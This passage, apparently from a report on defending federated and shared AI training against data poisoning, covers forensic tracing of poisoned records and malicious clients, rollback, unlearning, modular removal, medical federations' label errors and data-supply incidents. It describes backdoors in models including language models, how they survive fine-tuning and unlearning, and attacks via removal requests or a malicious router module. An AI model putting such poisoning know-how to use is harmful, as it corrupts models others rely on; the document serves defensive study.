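A suspicious update from a hospital may well come from poor labels. In *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise*, Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage such labels do to a model that outlines organs or tumours. They divided each of six sets of medical images, including lung scans, eye photographs and prostate tissue, among three to five simulated sites. Most of the "noisy" labels were outlines by a single expert, and the "clean" ones combined several experts' opinions. In one dataset, software drew the noisy outlines.

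They scored the results with the Dice measure, which is 100 when the model's outline matches the reference exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap. With plain averaging, switching all the sites from clean to noisy labels lowered the score by 1.5 to 7.1 points, depending on the dataset. The attacks on plain averaging in the first two rows of the table above lowered accuracy by 1.5 and 3.7 points. The tasks and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but a drop of a few points is clearly not proof of an attack. Bujotzek and colleagues note that a site with bad labels may be noticed only when the shared model gets worse.

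Noisy labels did more harm when they were concentrated in a few sites. With about half of the labels noisy at every site, the average loss across the six datasets was about one point. When some sites had only noisy labels and the others only clean ones, the loss was about three points, although the overall share of noisy labels was similar on average. An attack through one hospital would also concentrate errors in this way.

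In two of the six datasets, noisy sites outnumbered clean ones two to one. Robust aggregation relies on most participants being sound, so a median would have favoured the noisy sites. A bad labelling habit can easily spread to most of a consortium, although attackers would struggle to take over that many sites.

Software that tries to spot unreliable sites did not solve the problem. Bujotzek and colleagues tested FedA3I, which estimates whether each site tends to draw its outlines too large or too small and adjusts that site's influence. When some sites were noisy and the others clean, FedA3I beat plain averaging on only one of the six datasets. FedSelect, which chooses both which samples to train on and which sites to favour, was the best method overall, but plain averaging remained a strong competitor. If software cannot reliably correct for honest mistakes, it will probably do worse against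 an attacker who imitates them.

### Testing honest and hostile errors together

Bujotzek and colleagues included no deliberate attack, and the attack studies did not include doctors' real labelling errors. A new study could include both, since the benchmark's code is public. It would have to divide the larger datasets among 10 to 20 sites, because Krum hardly works with three. One site would plant a backdoor, several would have ordinary label errors, and one honest site would have unusual patients. The attacker should know which defence the server uses.

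The researchers would then record how often each defence ranked the attacker as more suspicious than the careless sites, and how often it excluded the unusual site. Repeating the test with visible updates, with sums from groups of four, with proofs of size and with added noise would show how much each privacy measure reduces detection.

Even if the defences could not tell careless sites from hostile ones, a consortium could use them to choose which hospitals to check. It could recheck a flagged hospital's labels without first deciding whether anyone had meant harm. Rechecking labels would not expose an attacker who altered only the model updates, so the consortium would also need evidence that each hospital had trained on the data it declared.

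Resolving the dispute over realism requires different evidence, on how often intruders stay inside a participant's systems long enough to alter updates over many rounds. Phone companies could publish the share of devices that fail their integrity checks, and national security agencies could count long intrusions at hospitals. Even a low rate would matter to a consortium. If 1% of hospitals suffered such an intrusion in a given year, a group of 20 would have about an 18% chance of including at least one.

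## Can a bad source be traced and removed after training?

Some poison will probably get past any consortium's checks. Supporters of federated governance argue that, with good records, the group can still repair the damage by finding the responsible source and undoing its influence. The group can often find the source once someone has caught a wrong answer, provided it still has the training data or the updates. Undoing the influence is much harder, and the only dependable methods retrain at least part of the model.

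### Narrowing the search with lineage

Suppose the March version of the pneumonia detector reads a certain kind of scan correctly and the April version misreads it. If the lineage records show that the April version added 32 batches of scans and changed nothing else, the fault probably lies in those batches. The consortium can retrain without half of them, see whether the fault disappears, and repeat the test on whichever half appears to cause it. Five training runs narrow the 32 batches to one. Without the records, the consortium would have to suspect all the data, the training program and the starting model.

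Repeatedly halving the set of suspect batches works badly when the fault depends on several batches together. Clarke and colleagues' poisoned data, for instance, produced a backdoor only after clean data was added to it. Comparing versions also requires a version from before the poisoning, which does not exist if the source contributed from the start. Lineage helps only after someone notices a fault, and a backdoor may go unnoticed for a long time.

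### Working back from a wrong answer

Forensic methods take one wrong answer and search for the training records behind it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, describe what they believe is the first such method for neural networks. Applied to a scan that the detector wrongly labels "clear", it would work like this:

1. For every training record, the software estimates how the model's final layer would change if the model forgot that record.
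2. It splits the records into two groups, so that records with similar effects stay together.
3. It makes a copy of the model forget one group and tests the copy on the scan. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the software clears that group.
4. It splits the remaining records again, and stops when it can clear no more.

The third step works because removing clean records raises the poison's share of the remaining data, so the wrong answer should not become less likely.

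Shan and colleagues tested their method for tracing poisoned records against six attacks on image and malware classifiers. At least 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. In the BadNets test on 50,000 small pictures, about 5,000 of them poisoned, the reported rates imply that it found roughly 4,945 poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged about 25 clean ones. Provenance records would make those mistakes fairly harmless, since thousands of flagged pictures would share one supplier. The best countermeasure they tried against the method lowered the rates by less than 4%.

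The method needs the model, all the training data and the exact input that produced the wrong answer. It also assumes that the attacker changed only the data and poisoned no more than half of it. A company that copies its departments' data into one place could meet these conditions, but the server in federated learning could not.

Tracing an attack would take much longer for a large language model. In ImageNet, which has 1.3 million pictures, it took between 2.4 and 3.4 hours. The 13-billion-parameter model in the 250-document study trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, about 200 times as many records. At the same speed per record, a search would take three to four weeks, and longer in practice because the model is much bigger. A chatbot's bad answer may also run to several paragraphs, whereas a classifier's error is a single wrong label. Results from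 classifiers are therefore weak evidence about language models. Lineage could make the search practical by first narrowing it to a few datasets.

### Tracing when the data stays in the hospitals

In federated learning, the server can trace updates instead of records. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, describe a method called FLForensics. During training, the server saves the shared model and each participant's update in some of the rounds. When someone later reports a misread scan, the server gives each hospital *i* a score:

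*s*ᵢ = −Σₜ *α*ₜ ∇ℓ(*x*, *y*; *w*ₜ) · *g*ₜᵢ

Here *x* is the scan, *y* is the wrong answer, *w*ₜ is the shared model in round *t*, *g*ₜᵢ is the hospital's update in that round, and *α*ₜ is the size of the training step. The loss ℓ is low when the model is confident in the wrong answer, and ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A positive score means the hospital's updates made the wrong answer more likely.

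An honest hospital can also get a high score. If most of its scans really are clear, its updates push the model towards "clear" for every scan. The server therefore calculates a second score, using a different input with the same label.

| Hospital | Score on the misread scan | Score on the other input |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | High | Low |
| Honest, with mostly clear scans | High | High |
| Honest, with few clear scans | Low | Low |

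Jia and colleagues prove that these patterns hold under assumptions they admit may fail in practice. They also tested the method on four image datasets and one set of tweets, usually with 100 simulated participants, 20 of them malicious. They report that it accurately traced both existing attacks and attacks designed to evade it, although defences during training had mostly failed. The method sorts participants into clusters, and 20 attackers can form one. A single malicious hospital in a group of 20 would be an outlier, which the method judges by a separate rule, so a consortium should test that case before relying on the method.

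*FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2023) looks for attackers during training. It compares each participant with the others and with its own past behaviour, and reports when an attack began and which part of the model it targeted. When data was unevenly distributed, it caught more than 96.88% of malicious updates on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.67% of honest ones.

Those rates look less impressive in a small group. With one attacker among 20 hospitals, the software would flag, on average, about one malicious update every round and one honest update every two rounds, so up to a third of the flags would be wrong. Random mistakes would even out over many rounds, but a hospital with unusual patients might be flagged repeatedly. The researchers also accept that the method sacrifices honest participants whose data changes abruptly, which could include a hospital that has just bought a new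 scanner.

Both methods need a trustworthy server that sees every update. A federation that hides updates through secure aggregation cannot trace a bad source this way unless it can reveal them under agreed conditions. The common rules would have to specify who may order the updates revealed and how strong the evidence must be before the group names a member as the source.

### Retraining, rolling back and FedRecover

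The surest remedy is to train a new model without the bad source, but even this can fail if some of the poison remains. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) cites earlier work showing that unidentified poisoned records can plant the trigger again during retraining. If an attacker planted 8,000 documents and a forensic search found 96.8% of them, about 250 would remain, which is as many as the attack on language models needed. Provenance records make it possible to remove everything the source supplied, which is safer than removing only the flagged records but also discards the source's good data.

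Rolling back means returning to a saved copy of the model from before the attack and continuing without the source. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that a server usually does not know when an attack began. Provenance records partly solve this problem, because the group can instead go back to the source's first contribution. But rolling back saves no training if the source was there from the first step, as is normal in a hospital consortium, where every member takes part in every round, and in language-model training that shuffles all its documents together. A developer could reduce the training lost in a rollback by leaving the least trusted sources until last, but there would then be less clean training afterwards to weaken any poison in them.

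FedRecover is designed to remove attackers' influence without making every participant repeat the whole training. The server keeps the shared model and all updates from every round. After the attackers are expelled, the server starts a new model and estimates what the honest participants would have sent, using their old updates and the differences between the old and new models. Participants do real training only in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large.

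In a test with handwritten digits, 40 of 100 simulated participants planted a backdoor that worked every time. Both FedRecover and full retraining cut its success rate to 1% and left the model with a 7% error rate. FedRecover saved the participants 88% of the work, which is consistent with its schedule of real training in about 222 of the 2,000 rounds. A model rebuilt from the old updates alone did little better than random guessing.

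The method also worked in most tests when detection was imperfect, although the error rate rose under plain averaging when 40% or more of the attackers went undetected. All the models were small. Cao and colleagues' mathematical guarantee relies on assumptions that may not hold for neural networks.

The server must also store the history. For 20 hospitals, 2,000 rounds and 100-megabyte updates, typical of a medium-sized image classifier, the updates would take up 4 terabytes. For a language model with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, they would take up 560 terabytes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that someone who broke into the server after training could misuse this history.

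### Unlearning

Unlearning methods adjust a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. If they worked reliably, tracing a bad source would be much more useful. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods, giving each a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. None removed every kind of poison as well as retraining did.

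The results depended heavily on the attack. In one test, 1,250 poisoned pictures cut an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean pictures raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. The same method usually failed against a targeted attack, but the model remained accurate on everything else, so a hospital that checked only overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

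Reversing the training steps for the poisoned records weakened targeted attacks on the image classifier, but it reduced the classifier to random guessing in the test with 1,250 poisoned pictures. The method did not bring a similar improvement to GPT-2, a small language model with 355 million parameters.

Common checks on unlearning can also mislead. They test whether an outsider can tell that a record was in the training data, and most of the methods did well on them. But when Pawelczyk and colleagues hid random noise in some training pictures, the model still responded to that specific noise after unlearning, so traces of the data remained.

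They suggest two reasons. Poison moves a model's parameters further than the same amount of ordinary data, so a short repair may not move them all the way back. It also seems to move them in a direction that training on clean data hardly affects. Their experiments support both ideas but used much simpler models, so these explanations are plausible but not established.

Later evidence is mixed. Schoepf and Foster's method works when the group has identified only some of the poison, and it reduced the average accuracy loss from unlearning to 1.41%, from 5.68% with the older method it builds on. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on image classifiers with a known set of poisoned images and again found that success varied a lot with the attack. In April 2026, Hershkovitz still described unlearning and forensic attribution as "immature and costly".

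Removal requests can be part of an attack. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who adds poisoned records together with others that cancel their effect. The model behaves normally until the developer removes the second set at the attacker's request, which lets the poison take effect. A federation that lets hospitals withdraw their data at any time is exposed to this attack. When a member withdraws part of its data, the group could retest the model or remove everything that member supplied, but a partner hospital might have supplied the poisoned records, which would then remain.

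### Modules that a developer can leave out

A different approach is to build the model so that each source's influence stays in a separate part. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes such a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers first train a shared model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner then freezes a copy of this model, trains an additional module on 50 billion tokens of its own data, and shares only the module, not the data.

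The developers combine the modules into one model. For each token, a router chooses which modules to use, four out of eight in the full version. Because every owner trained against the same frozen model and never against another owner's module, the developers can leave out a module without retraining the rest. When they removed the module trained on news, the model became worse at writing news, but its results on unrelated tasks hardly changed. The design also performed respectably in a smaller version with four modules, which scored 47.8 on average, compared with 46.3 for an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation and had access to all the data, and 51.5 for one that used twice as much computation.

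The security test that Shi and colleagues describe concerns privacy, not poisoning. They tried to extract training documents from the model and recovered 0.7% of a sample when the model included the module trained on those documents. A data owner trains both the module and the numbers that determine when the router uses it, so an attacker could try to make the router choose a malicious module more often than its subject warrants. Until someone removes it, a poisoned module could do as much harm as poisoned data in an ordinary model.

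Removing a module should work well if the poison is confined to it, but the router is one likely way for it to spread. After combining the modules, the developers can fine-tune the router on public text that the owners help to select, so an attacker's choices could influence it for everyone. The developers should therefore repeat this fine-tuning, which takes only 5 billion tokens, after dropping a module. Modules do not help against poison in the shared public text, which supplies about 70% of the training tokens and is the part most open to strangers.

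### What each remedy costs

Suppose a developer budgets $10 million for a training run and spends it evenly over the run. After 80% of the run, someone discovers a backdoor and uses lineage records to trace it to a source that has supplied data since the 30% mark. The developer has a saved copy of the model from that point. For the modular design, the table uses FlexOlmo's proportions, in which one module takes 50 billion of 1.4 trillion tokens, or 3.6% of the budget.

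| Remedy | Work lost or added | Final bill | Is the poison gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart without the source | $8 million | $18 million | Yes, if no other source supplied any |
| Roll back to 30% | $5 million | $15 million | Yes, on the same condition |
| Unlearn, with 10% of the computation so far | $0.8 million | $10.8 million | Not reliably |
| Drop the source's module | $0.36 million | $10 million | Yes, if the poison is only in that module |

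The last row assumes that the source trained its own module from the start. If its data went into the shared model instead, the developer would have to roll back or restart that model and then retrain every module built on it. Rollback is also less attractive if the developer discovers the bad source after release, because it loses 70% of a finished run and any testing and fine-tuning that followed.

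### Models built on a poisoned model

Backdoors survived fine-tuning in the experiments that NIST cites, probably because fine-tuning starts from the old parameters and changes them only as far as the new examples require. If none of those examples contains the trigger, none of them corrects the backdoored behaviour. Backdoors also persisted in FLTracer's federated learning experiments, where most took hold within about 30 rounds and lasted for more than 200. Poison that only shifts a preference can fade, as it did in Graf and colleagues' experiments.

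Repairing a poisoned model does not repair the models already built from it. A hospital that fine-tuned the poisoned version must obtain the clean one and repeat its fine-tuning. Anyone who built on the hospital's model must then do the same. Lineage records must run in both directions, so that the hospital knows which version it started from and the supplier knows which users to warn. Nobody has a complete list of users for a model that anyone can download.

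### A staged attack

A consortium could test tracing and removal together by secretly poisoning its own model. An organiser would choose one member, record which data or updates that member altered and when, and then give investigating teams one wrong answer from the model. Half the teams would also get lineage records. The organiser would measure how long each team took, how often it accused an honest member, and whether it found all the poison. Some exercises should use label errors instead of an attack, to see whether teams mistake them for sabotage.

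The teams would then try each remedy on copies of the same model, and the organiser would retest the trigger immediately and after further fine-tuning. The attack from the 250-document study would be suitable for language models, and that study's larger models would be a much harder test of unlearning than GPT-2.

FlexOlmo would need a separate test. Its developers have released the model, so a tester could add a module with a backdoor and measure how often the trigger works before and after removing the module, with and without fine-tuning the router. At the speed of the shared model's training, 512 processors could train a full-sized module in less than four hours. If the backdoor disappeared completely, a federation could remove a bad member's contribution from a language model with little computation. If it survived because of the router, the developers would know which step to change.

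## What has happened where federated governance is in use

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of poisoning or tampering in the same kind of training pipeline with and without federated governance. Researchers have simulated attacks to compare defences within federated learning, as Zhang and colleagues did in their benchmark, but these simulations leave out the governance rules around it. Evidence from working federations is therefore indirect, and most of it concerns honest mistakes in medical data and whether checks caught them. A check that misses careless mistakes will probably also miss an attacker who imitates them, and even one that catches such mistakes may miss an attacker.

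### What medical federations gained

The largest published example is FeTS, the brain-tumour federation. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes how it trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a tumour too rare for any single hospital to collect a large dataset. Of its 71 sites, 49 trained the model on their own patients' data, 16 were the source of public data for a starting model, and the organisers held back six for testing.

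In *Real-world federated learning in radiology* (2024), Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues connected six of the 38 hospitals in RACOON, a network of German university hospitals. In *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* (2026), Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues predicted how patients with anal cancer fare after treatment. They scored their models with the c-index, the share of patient pairs in which a model correctly ranks who does worse. Guessing would score 0.5.

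| Federation | Task | Size | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pati and colleagues | Outline brain tumours on MRI scans | 71 sites, 6,314 patients | Scores 15–27% above the starting model's at sites that took no part in training |
| Bujotzek and colleagues | Outline lung disease on CT scans | 6 hospitals | Jointly trained models ranked above each hospital's own model in every comparison |
| Theophanous and colleagues | Predict survival and relapse | 16 centres, 1,705 patients | c-index of 0.72–0.79 at two outside centres, against 0.60–0.70 for a model from one centre |

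These gains explain why hospitals accept the extra work of federating, but they are not evidence of security. An intermediate brain-tumour model, trained on 2,471 patients from 35 sites, did about as well on outside patients as the final model, which was trained on 65 sites. This matters for poisoning because a federation of that size could probably leave out a doubtful site with little loss of average accuracy, although it might lose its only data on some kinds of patients.

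### Site 48

Pati and colleagues gave every site a written protocol for outlining tumours, with pictures of common errors, and held interactive training sessions. Software drafted the outlines, and specialists at each site were supposed to correct and approve them. In a survey after the project, 96% of the sites called the documentation essential.

Errors still got through. The organisers monitored the shared model's scores by hand during training, and they could find and correct faults that lowered the overall score. They found subtler faults only after training, when they looked for sites where the shared model did unusually badly. One such site, Site 48, had contributed 46 patients with wrong outlines.

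This worked because each site tests the shared model on a fifth of its own patients. Site 48's test cases apparently contained the same kind of errors as its training cases, so the predictions of a model that had learned mainly from other hospitals didn't match their labels. This is a better test of labels than George and colleagues' design, in which a hospital scores its own updated model, so a model that has learned the wrong labels passes. But it depends on the site's honesty, because an attacker could corrupt only the training cases or report false scores. A backdoor would also hardly change the scores.

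Pati and colleagues conclude that federated learning is robust to faulty data, because the shared model kept improving despite the faulty data from Site 48. That site held less than 1% of the patients in the training phase, so this is weak evidence about larger faults. The researchers also say they do not know how much better the model would have been without that site's data. They had no automated way to assess the data that sites contributed, and they recommend software that alerts a site when its scores drop.

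The federation also relied heavily on trust. Members knew each other personally, and Pati and colleagues judged this sufficient when combined with encrypted connections and trusted hardware. They listed poisoned updates among the remaining threats but did not test for them.

### One case in ten

A later competition drew on the same federation, and its organisers had a rare chance to check labels directly. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) reports that in 2022 the organisers sent 41 tumour-outlining models to 32 institutions, which tested them on their own patients' scans. Afterwards, 16 institutions could share the scans of 1,201 patients. One organiser reviewed them and found major errors in 125 cases (10.4%). Some outlines were empty, some scans were duplicates, and in 43 cases someone had marked blood as tumour.

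The federation's sites had used the common protocol and expert correction, and the earlier project had run sanity checks on their outlines. An error rate of one case in ten is high after that much governance. If an attacker altered 1% of the outlines, they would be mixed in with ten times as many honest errors. Removing the faulty cases did not significantly change the competition's results, but these cases were test data, so no model was trained on the errors.

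The organisers also found a way to shorten the search for errors. They compared each outline with one drawn by the winning model of an earlier competition and sorted the cases by how well the two agreed. The fifth of cases with the worst agreement contained 54.4% of the errors, so a reviewer would have found 68 of the 125 errors by checking about 240 of the 1,201 patients. A hospital could run the same comparison on its own scans without sending them anywhere.

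The shortcut would miss the other 57 errors. The public training data also contained outlines that confused blood with tumour, so a model trained on it may repeat the mistake and produce an outline that matches the faulty label. Poisoned data that many sites got from a common supplier could go undetected in the same way.

The next competition provides less evidence about governance. In *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (Linardos, Pati and colleagues, 2025), six teams competed to combine model updates in a simulation on one machine. The competition measured accuracy and efficiency, with no attackers. Its labels were checked more strictly than the federation's, because one of two senior neuroradiologists had to approve each case and sent poor outlines back. The 2022 competition's test patients included some whose outlines had passed this central review and others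 whose outlines only their own hospital had approved. If the 1,201 inspected cases include enough of each, comparing their error rates would be an easy first test of central against local checking.

### Rules that left room for interpretation

The German hospitals' main problem was that their common rules were too loose. Readers at three hospitals drew the outlines by hand, while those at the other three corrected outlines that software had drafted. Bujotzek and colleagues noticed the difference when they analysed the shapes, because the software-drafted outlines fell into more separate pieces. They blame the loose rules for poorer models, and also found that adding hospitals did not always improve the result.

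Their software checked each file's dimensions, orientation and number of labels before training. Some invalid samples passed, and the team found them only by inspecting the data by hand after the model did worse at particular hospitals. Their guide calls such samples "malicious data", but the context suggests the files were faulty, and they report no attack. The server also gave each hospital equal weight regardless of how many scans it had, so a small hospital with bad data counted as much as a large one with good data.

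In the anal-cancer study, each centre spot-checked its own data for coding errors and outliers. Theophanous and colleagues consider this an advantage of federation, because staff could easily go back to a patient's file. This is a fair point and supports the claim that people close to the data are best placed to correct it. But the main paper doesn't report how many errors the centres found, and there was no central dataset for comparison.

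The researchers also repeatedly trained the model on 13 of the 14 centres and tested it on the one left out. This could help to expose a bad centre, since one with scrambled outcomes should stand out, much as Site 48 did. Average scores for the three outcomes barely fell in this test, from 0.68, 0.71 and 0.69 to 0.67, 0.69 and 0.66, which suggests that the model did not depend on any one centre.

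Published work on medical federated learning often leaves out details an outsider would need to judge a site's data. *Recent methodological advances in federated learning for healthcare* (2024) covers 89 studies, only one of which explained how the researchers had selected the patients at each site. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (October 2026) still recommended that federations define who approves model updates and who responds to security problems.

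### Health-record networks

Networks that share health records for research have enforced common rules for longer, although they mostly use the records for statistics and not to train AI. PCORnet, a US network, keeps records at each member institution in a common format. According to *Assessing and improving research readiness in PCORnet®* (Marsolo, Qualls and colleagues, 2025), members refresh their data every three months and run a standard set of checks, and only summary results leave the site. If a member fails a required check, the network cannot use its data until the member fixes the problem. Most checks are "investigative", meaning the member must look into a failure and plan a remedy if one is possible.

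Marsolo and colleagues followed 51 long-standing sites from October 2019 to October 2024:

| Check | Sites failing in 2019 | Sites failing in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results state their units | 54% | About 6% |
| Prescriptions use suitable standard drug codes | 16% | About 8% |
| No month has an abnormal number of records | 42% | About 30% |

Large improvements can accompany common rules when sites are able to fix the problem. But every site received the checks, so there is no comparison group. Members also had a financial reason to improve their data, because their funding contracts required them to report progress on its quality, and Marsolo and colleagues note that suppliers of hospital software were standardising their databases too. PCORnet introduces new checks at the start of each cycle, and it could measure the effect of the rule itself by first giving a new check to a random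 half of its sites.

Results improved least on the checks that come closest to testing whether a record is true. The share of sites with dates in the future, dates in an impossible order or extreme values stayed roughly constant, and usually the same sites failed. Marsolo and colleagues attribute this mainly to how hospitals record care, which the network cannot change.

Another group of checks looks for large numbers of records that appear or vanish between one refresh and the next. These checks are the closest the network has to tampering detection. They flag different sites each time, usually for innocent reasons such as a new hospital, a lost data feed or a software change. If an intruder deleted thousands of records, the checks would flag it, but staff are used to explaining such alerts away. The network added the check on monthly numbers after discovering that one site had dropped a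 whole quarter's records from the data it extracted for a study.

Sites with persistently more failures tended to take part in fewer studies or to lack staff who prepare data for research. This supports the worry about the weakest member and gives a federation a practical way to predict which member that will be.

OHDSI, an international community that shares a different record format, leaves more to its members. Marsolo and colleagues describe its process as voluntary or "self-attesting". Its Data Quality Dashboard has more than 3,000 automatic checks, and each data holder typically runs it locally (*Privacy-preserving data quality assessment for federated health data networks*, 2026). Blacketer (2020) reported results from 39 databases. At least three lacked end dates for some prescriptions, so researchers could not use those records to work out how long patients had taken a drug.

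EHDEN, a European network that uses the OHDSI format, added outside review and funding. *Advancing Real-World Evidence Through a Federated Health Data Network (EHDEN)* (Blacketer, Schuemie and colleagues, 2025) describes 210 data sources in 30 countries. The network paid each partner 30% of its grant for a plan to convert the data, 40% for carrying it out and the last 30% after a final inspection. Partners ran the dashboard a median of three times, at first with the default pass marks and later with marks adjusted to each data source. The adjustment is reasonable because a cancer registry and a family doctor's records differ a lot, but a dishonest partner with a say in its own pass mark could loosen it to get bad data through.

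*Migrating longitudinal African mental health data* (2026) reports that data from INSPIRE, an African research network, passed 98% of the dashboard's checks, including all those on completeness and plausibility. The checks test whether a diagnosis has a valid code and a possible date, so data containing false diagnoses can also have a high pass rate.

### Do company departments follow the rules?

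Companies have published much less. For *Towards Avoiding the Data Mess* (2023), Bode, Kühl and colleagues interviewed 15 industry experts about introducing a data mesh. The experts described difficulties with moving to federated governance, making departments responsible for the data they publish, and understanding the data mesh concept. The paper's recommendations include a steering unit that works across departments, which moves the design back towards the hub-and-spoke model that Angélil and Migon favour.

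Fifteen interviews can show what makes adoption hard, but not how often departments break the rules. Companies that enforce rules through software (policy-as-code) could easily report that figure, because their platforms can log every blocked dataset and every exception a manager grants. Without such figures, no one can tell whether policy-as-code in a typical company stops bad data or mostly produces exceptions.

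### What European law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the data used to develop a high-risk AI system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also document where the data came from and how they prepared it. Article 15, which mentions data poisoning, requires technical measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pretrained components.

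The EU AI Act generally classes AI that works as a medical device as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies its duties for high-risk systems to such AI from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as August 2028. Nobody can yet measure whether the duties make hospital models safer.

The duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so it would probably not cover a project like the German one until someone turned the model into a product. The provider would then have to vouch for data it may never have seen, and could do so only through contracts with the hospitals. Site 48 shows how much can go undiscovered under a contract.

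The European Health Data Space, the planned network in which Abtahi and colleagues imagine several compromised countries, has its own regulation, in force since March 2025. Most of its rules on reusing health records for research and AI will apply from March 2029. Datasets collected with public money must then carry a quality label covering their documentation, completeness, accuracy and origin. This information is useful for assessing a supplier, but none of it concerns deliberate manipulation. If the label relies on the kind of automatic checks that PCORnet and OHDSI run, those checks will be good at finding missing units but poor at finding false diagnoses.

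### What policy reports recommend

Policy researchers have mostly written about the suppliers of data for large models. In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (2024), Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur propose measures for each stage of the supply chain, including filtering harmful content, requiring developers and vendors to report on datasets, improving the security of stored data, and requiring vendors to check who their customers are. Checking customers guards against the misuse of data, but a rule against poisoning would also have to require buyers to check their vendors.

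Justin Sherman's *Securing Data in the AI Supply Chain* (Atlantic Council, 2025) gives more weight to that direction. Sherman advises organisations to map the data their AI depends on and to extend their existing supplier checks to it. Both works, like the joint guidance from the NSA and its partners, argue from known risks and from practice in other fields, and none of the three measures whether its proposals reduce poisoning. Hershkovitz relies more on laboratory attacks, which are better evidence that the threat exists than that any particular policy would stop it.

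The reports' shared advice to find out who supplies the data is sensible, and a federation is well placed to follow it because its members have already signed agreements with each other. The brain-tumour results suggest adding a rule that someone outside the supplying organisation should look at a sample of its data, which the reports do not emphasise.

### Incidents at suppliers and shared datasets

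In two well-documented incidents involving shared AI resources, outsiders discovered the problem. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image links, included over 1,000 links to confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the list's publisher, had used automatic filters for unsafe content, but they missed these images. The researchers found them largely by comparing hashes with those of abuse images that child-protection organisations had already identified. LAION withdrew the list and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

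This was contamination rather than poisoning, since nobody has suggested that an attacker planted those links to influence a model. It does show that hashes can be useful without a trusted original, because they can identify content that someone has already found to be bad. A federation could keep a similar shared list of hashes of poisoned files, and each hospital could search its own data for matches without showing its records to anyone.

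In December 2023, the security company Lasso reported finding more than 1,600 working access tokens for Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets. Developers had left them in publicly visible code. Several hundred allowed the holder to change files, and some gave control over the accounts of prominent projects, including Meta's Llama 2. Lasso did not report that anyone had used the tokens to alter data, but anyone who found one that allowed changes could have done so under the owner's name.

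Neither resource was under federated governance, so the incidents cannot show whether it would have helped. A simple shared rule would have covered the stolen tokens. If publishers sign each dataset with a key stored separately from their website login, and users refuse files without a valid signature, an intruder with only a stolen token can replace a file but cannot get anyone to train on it.
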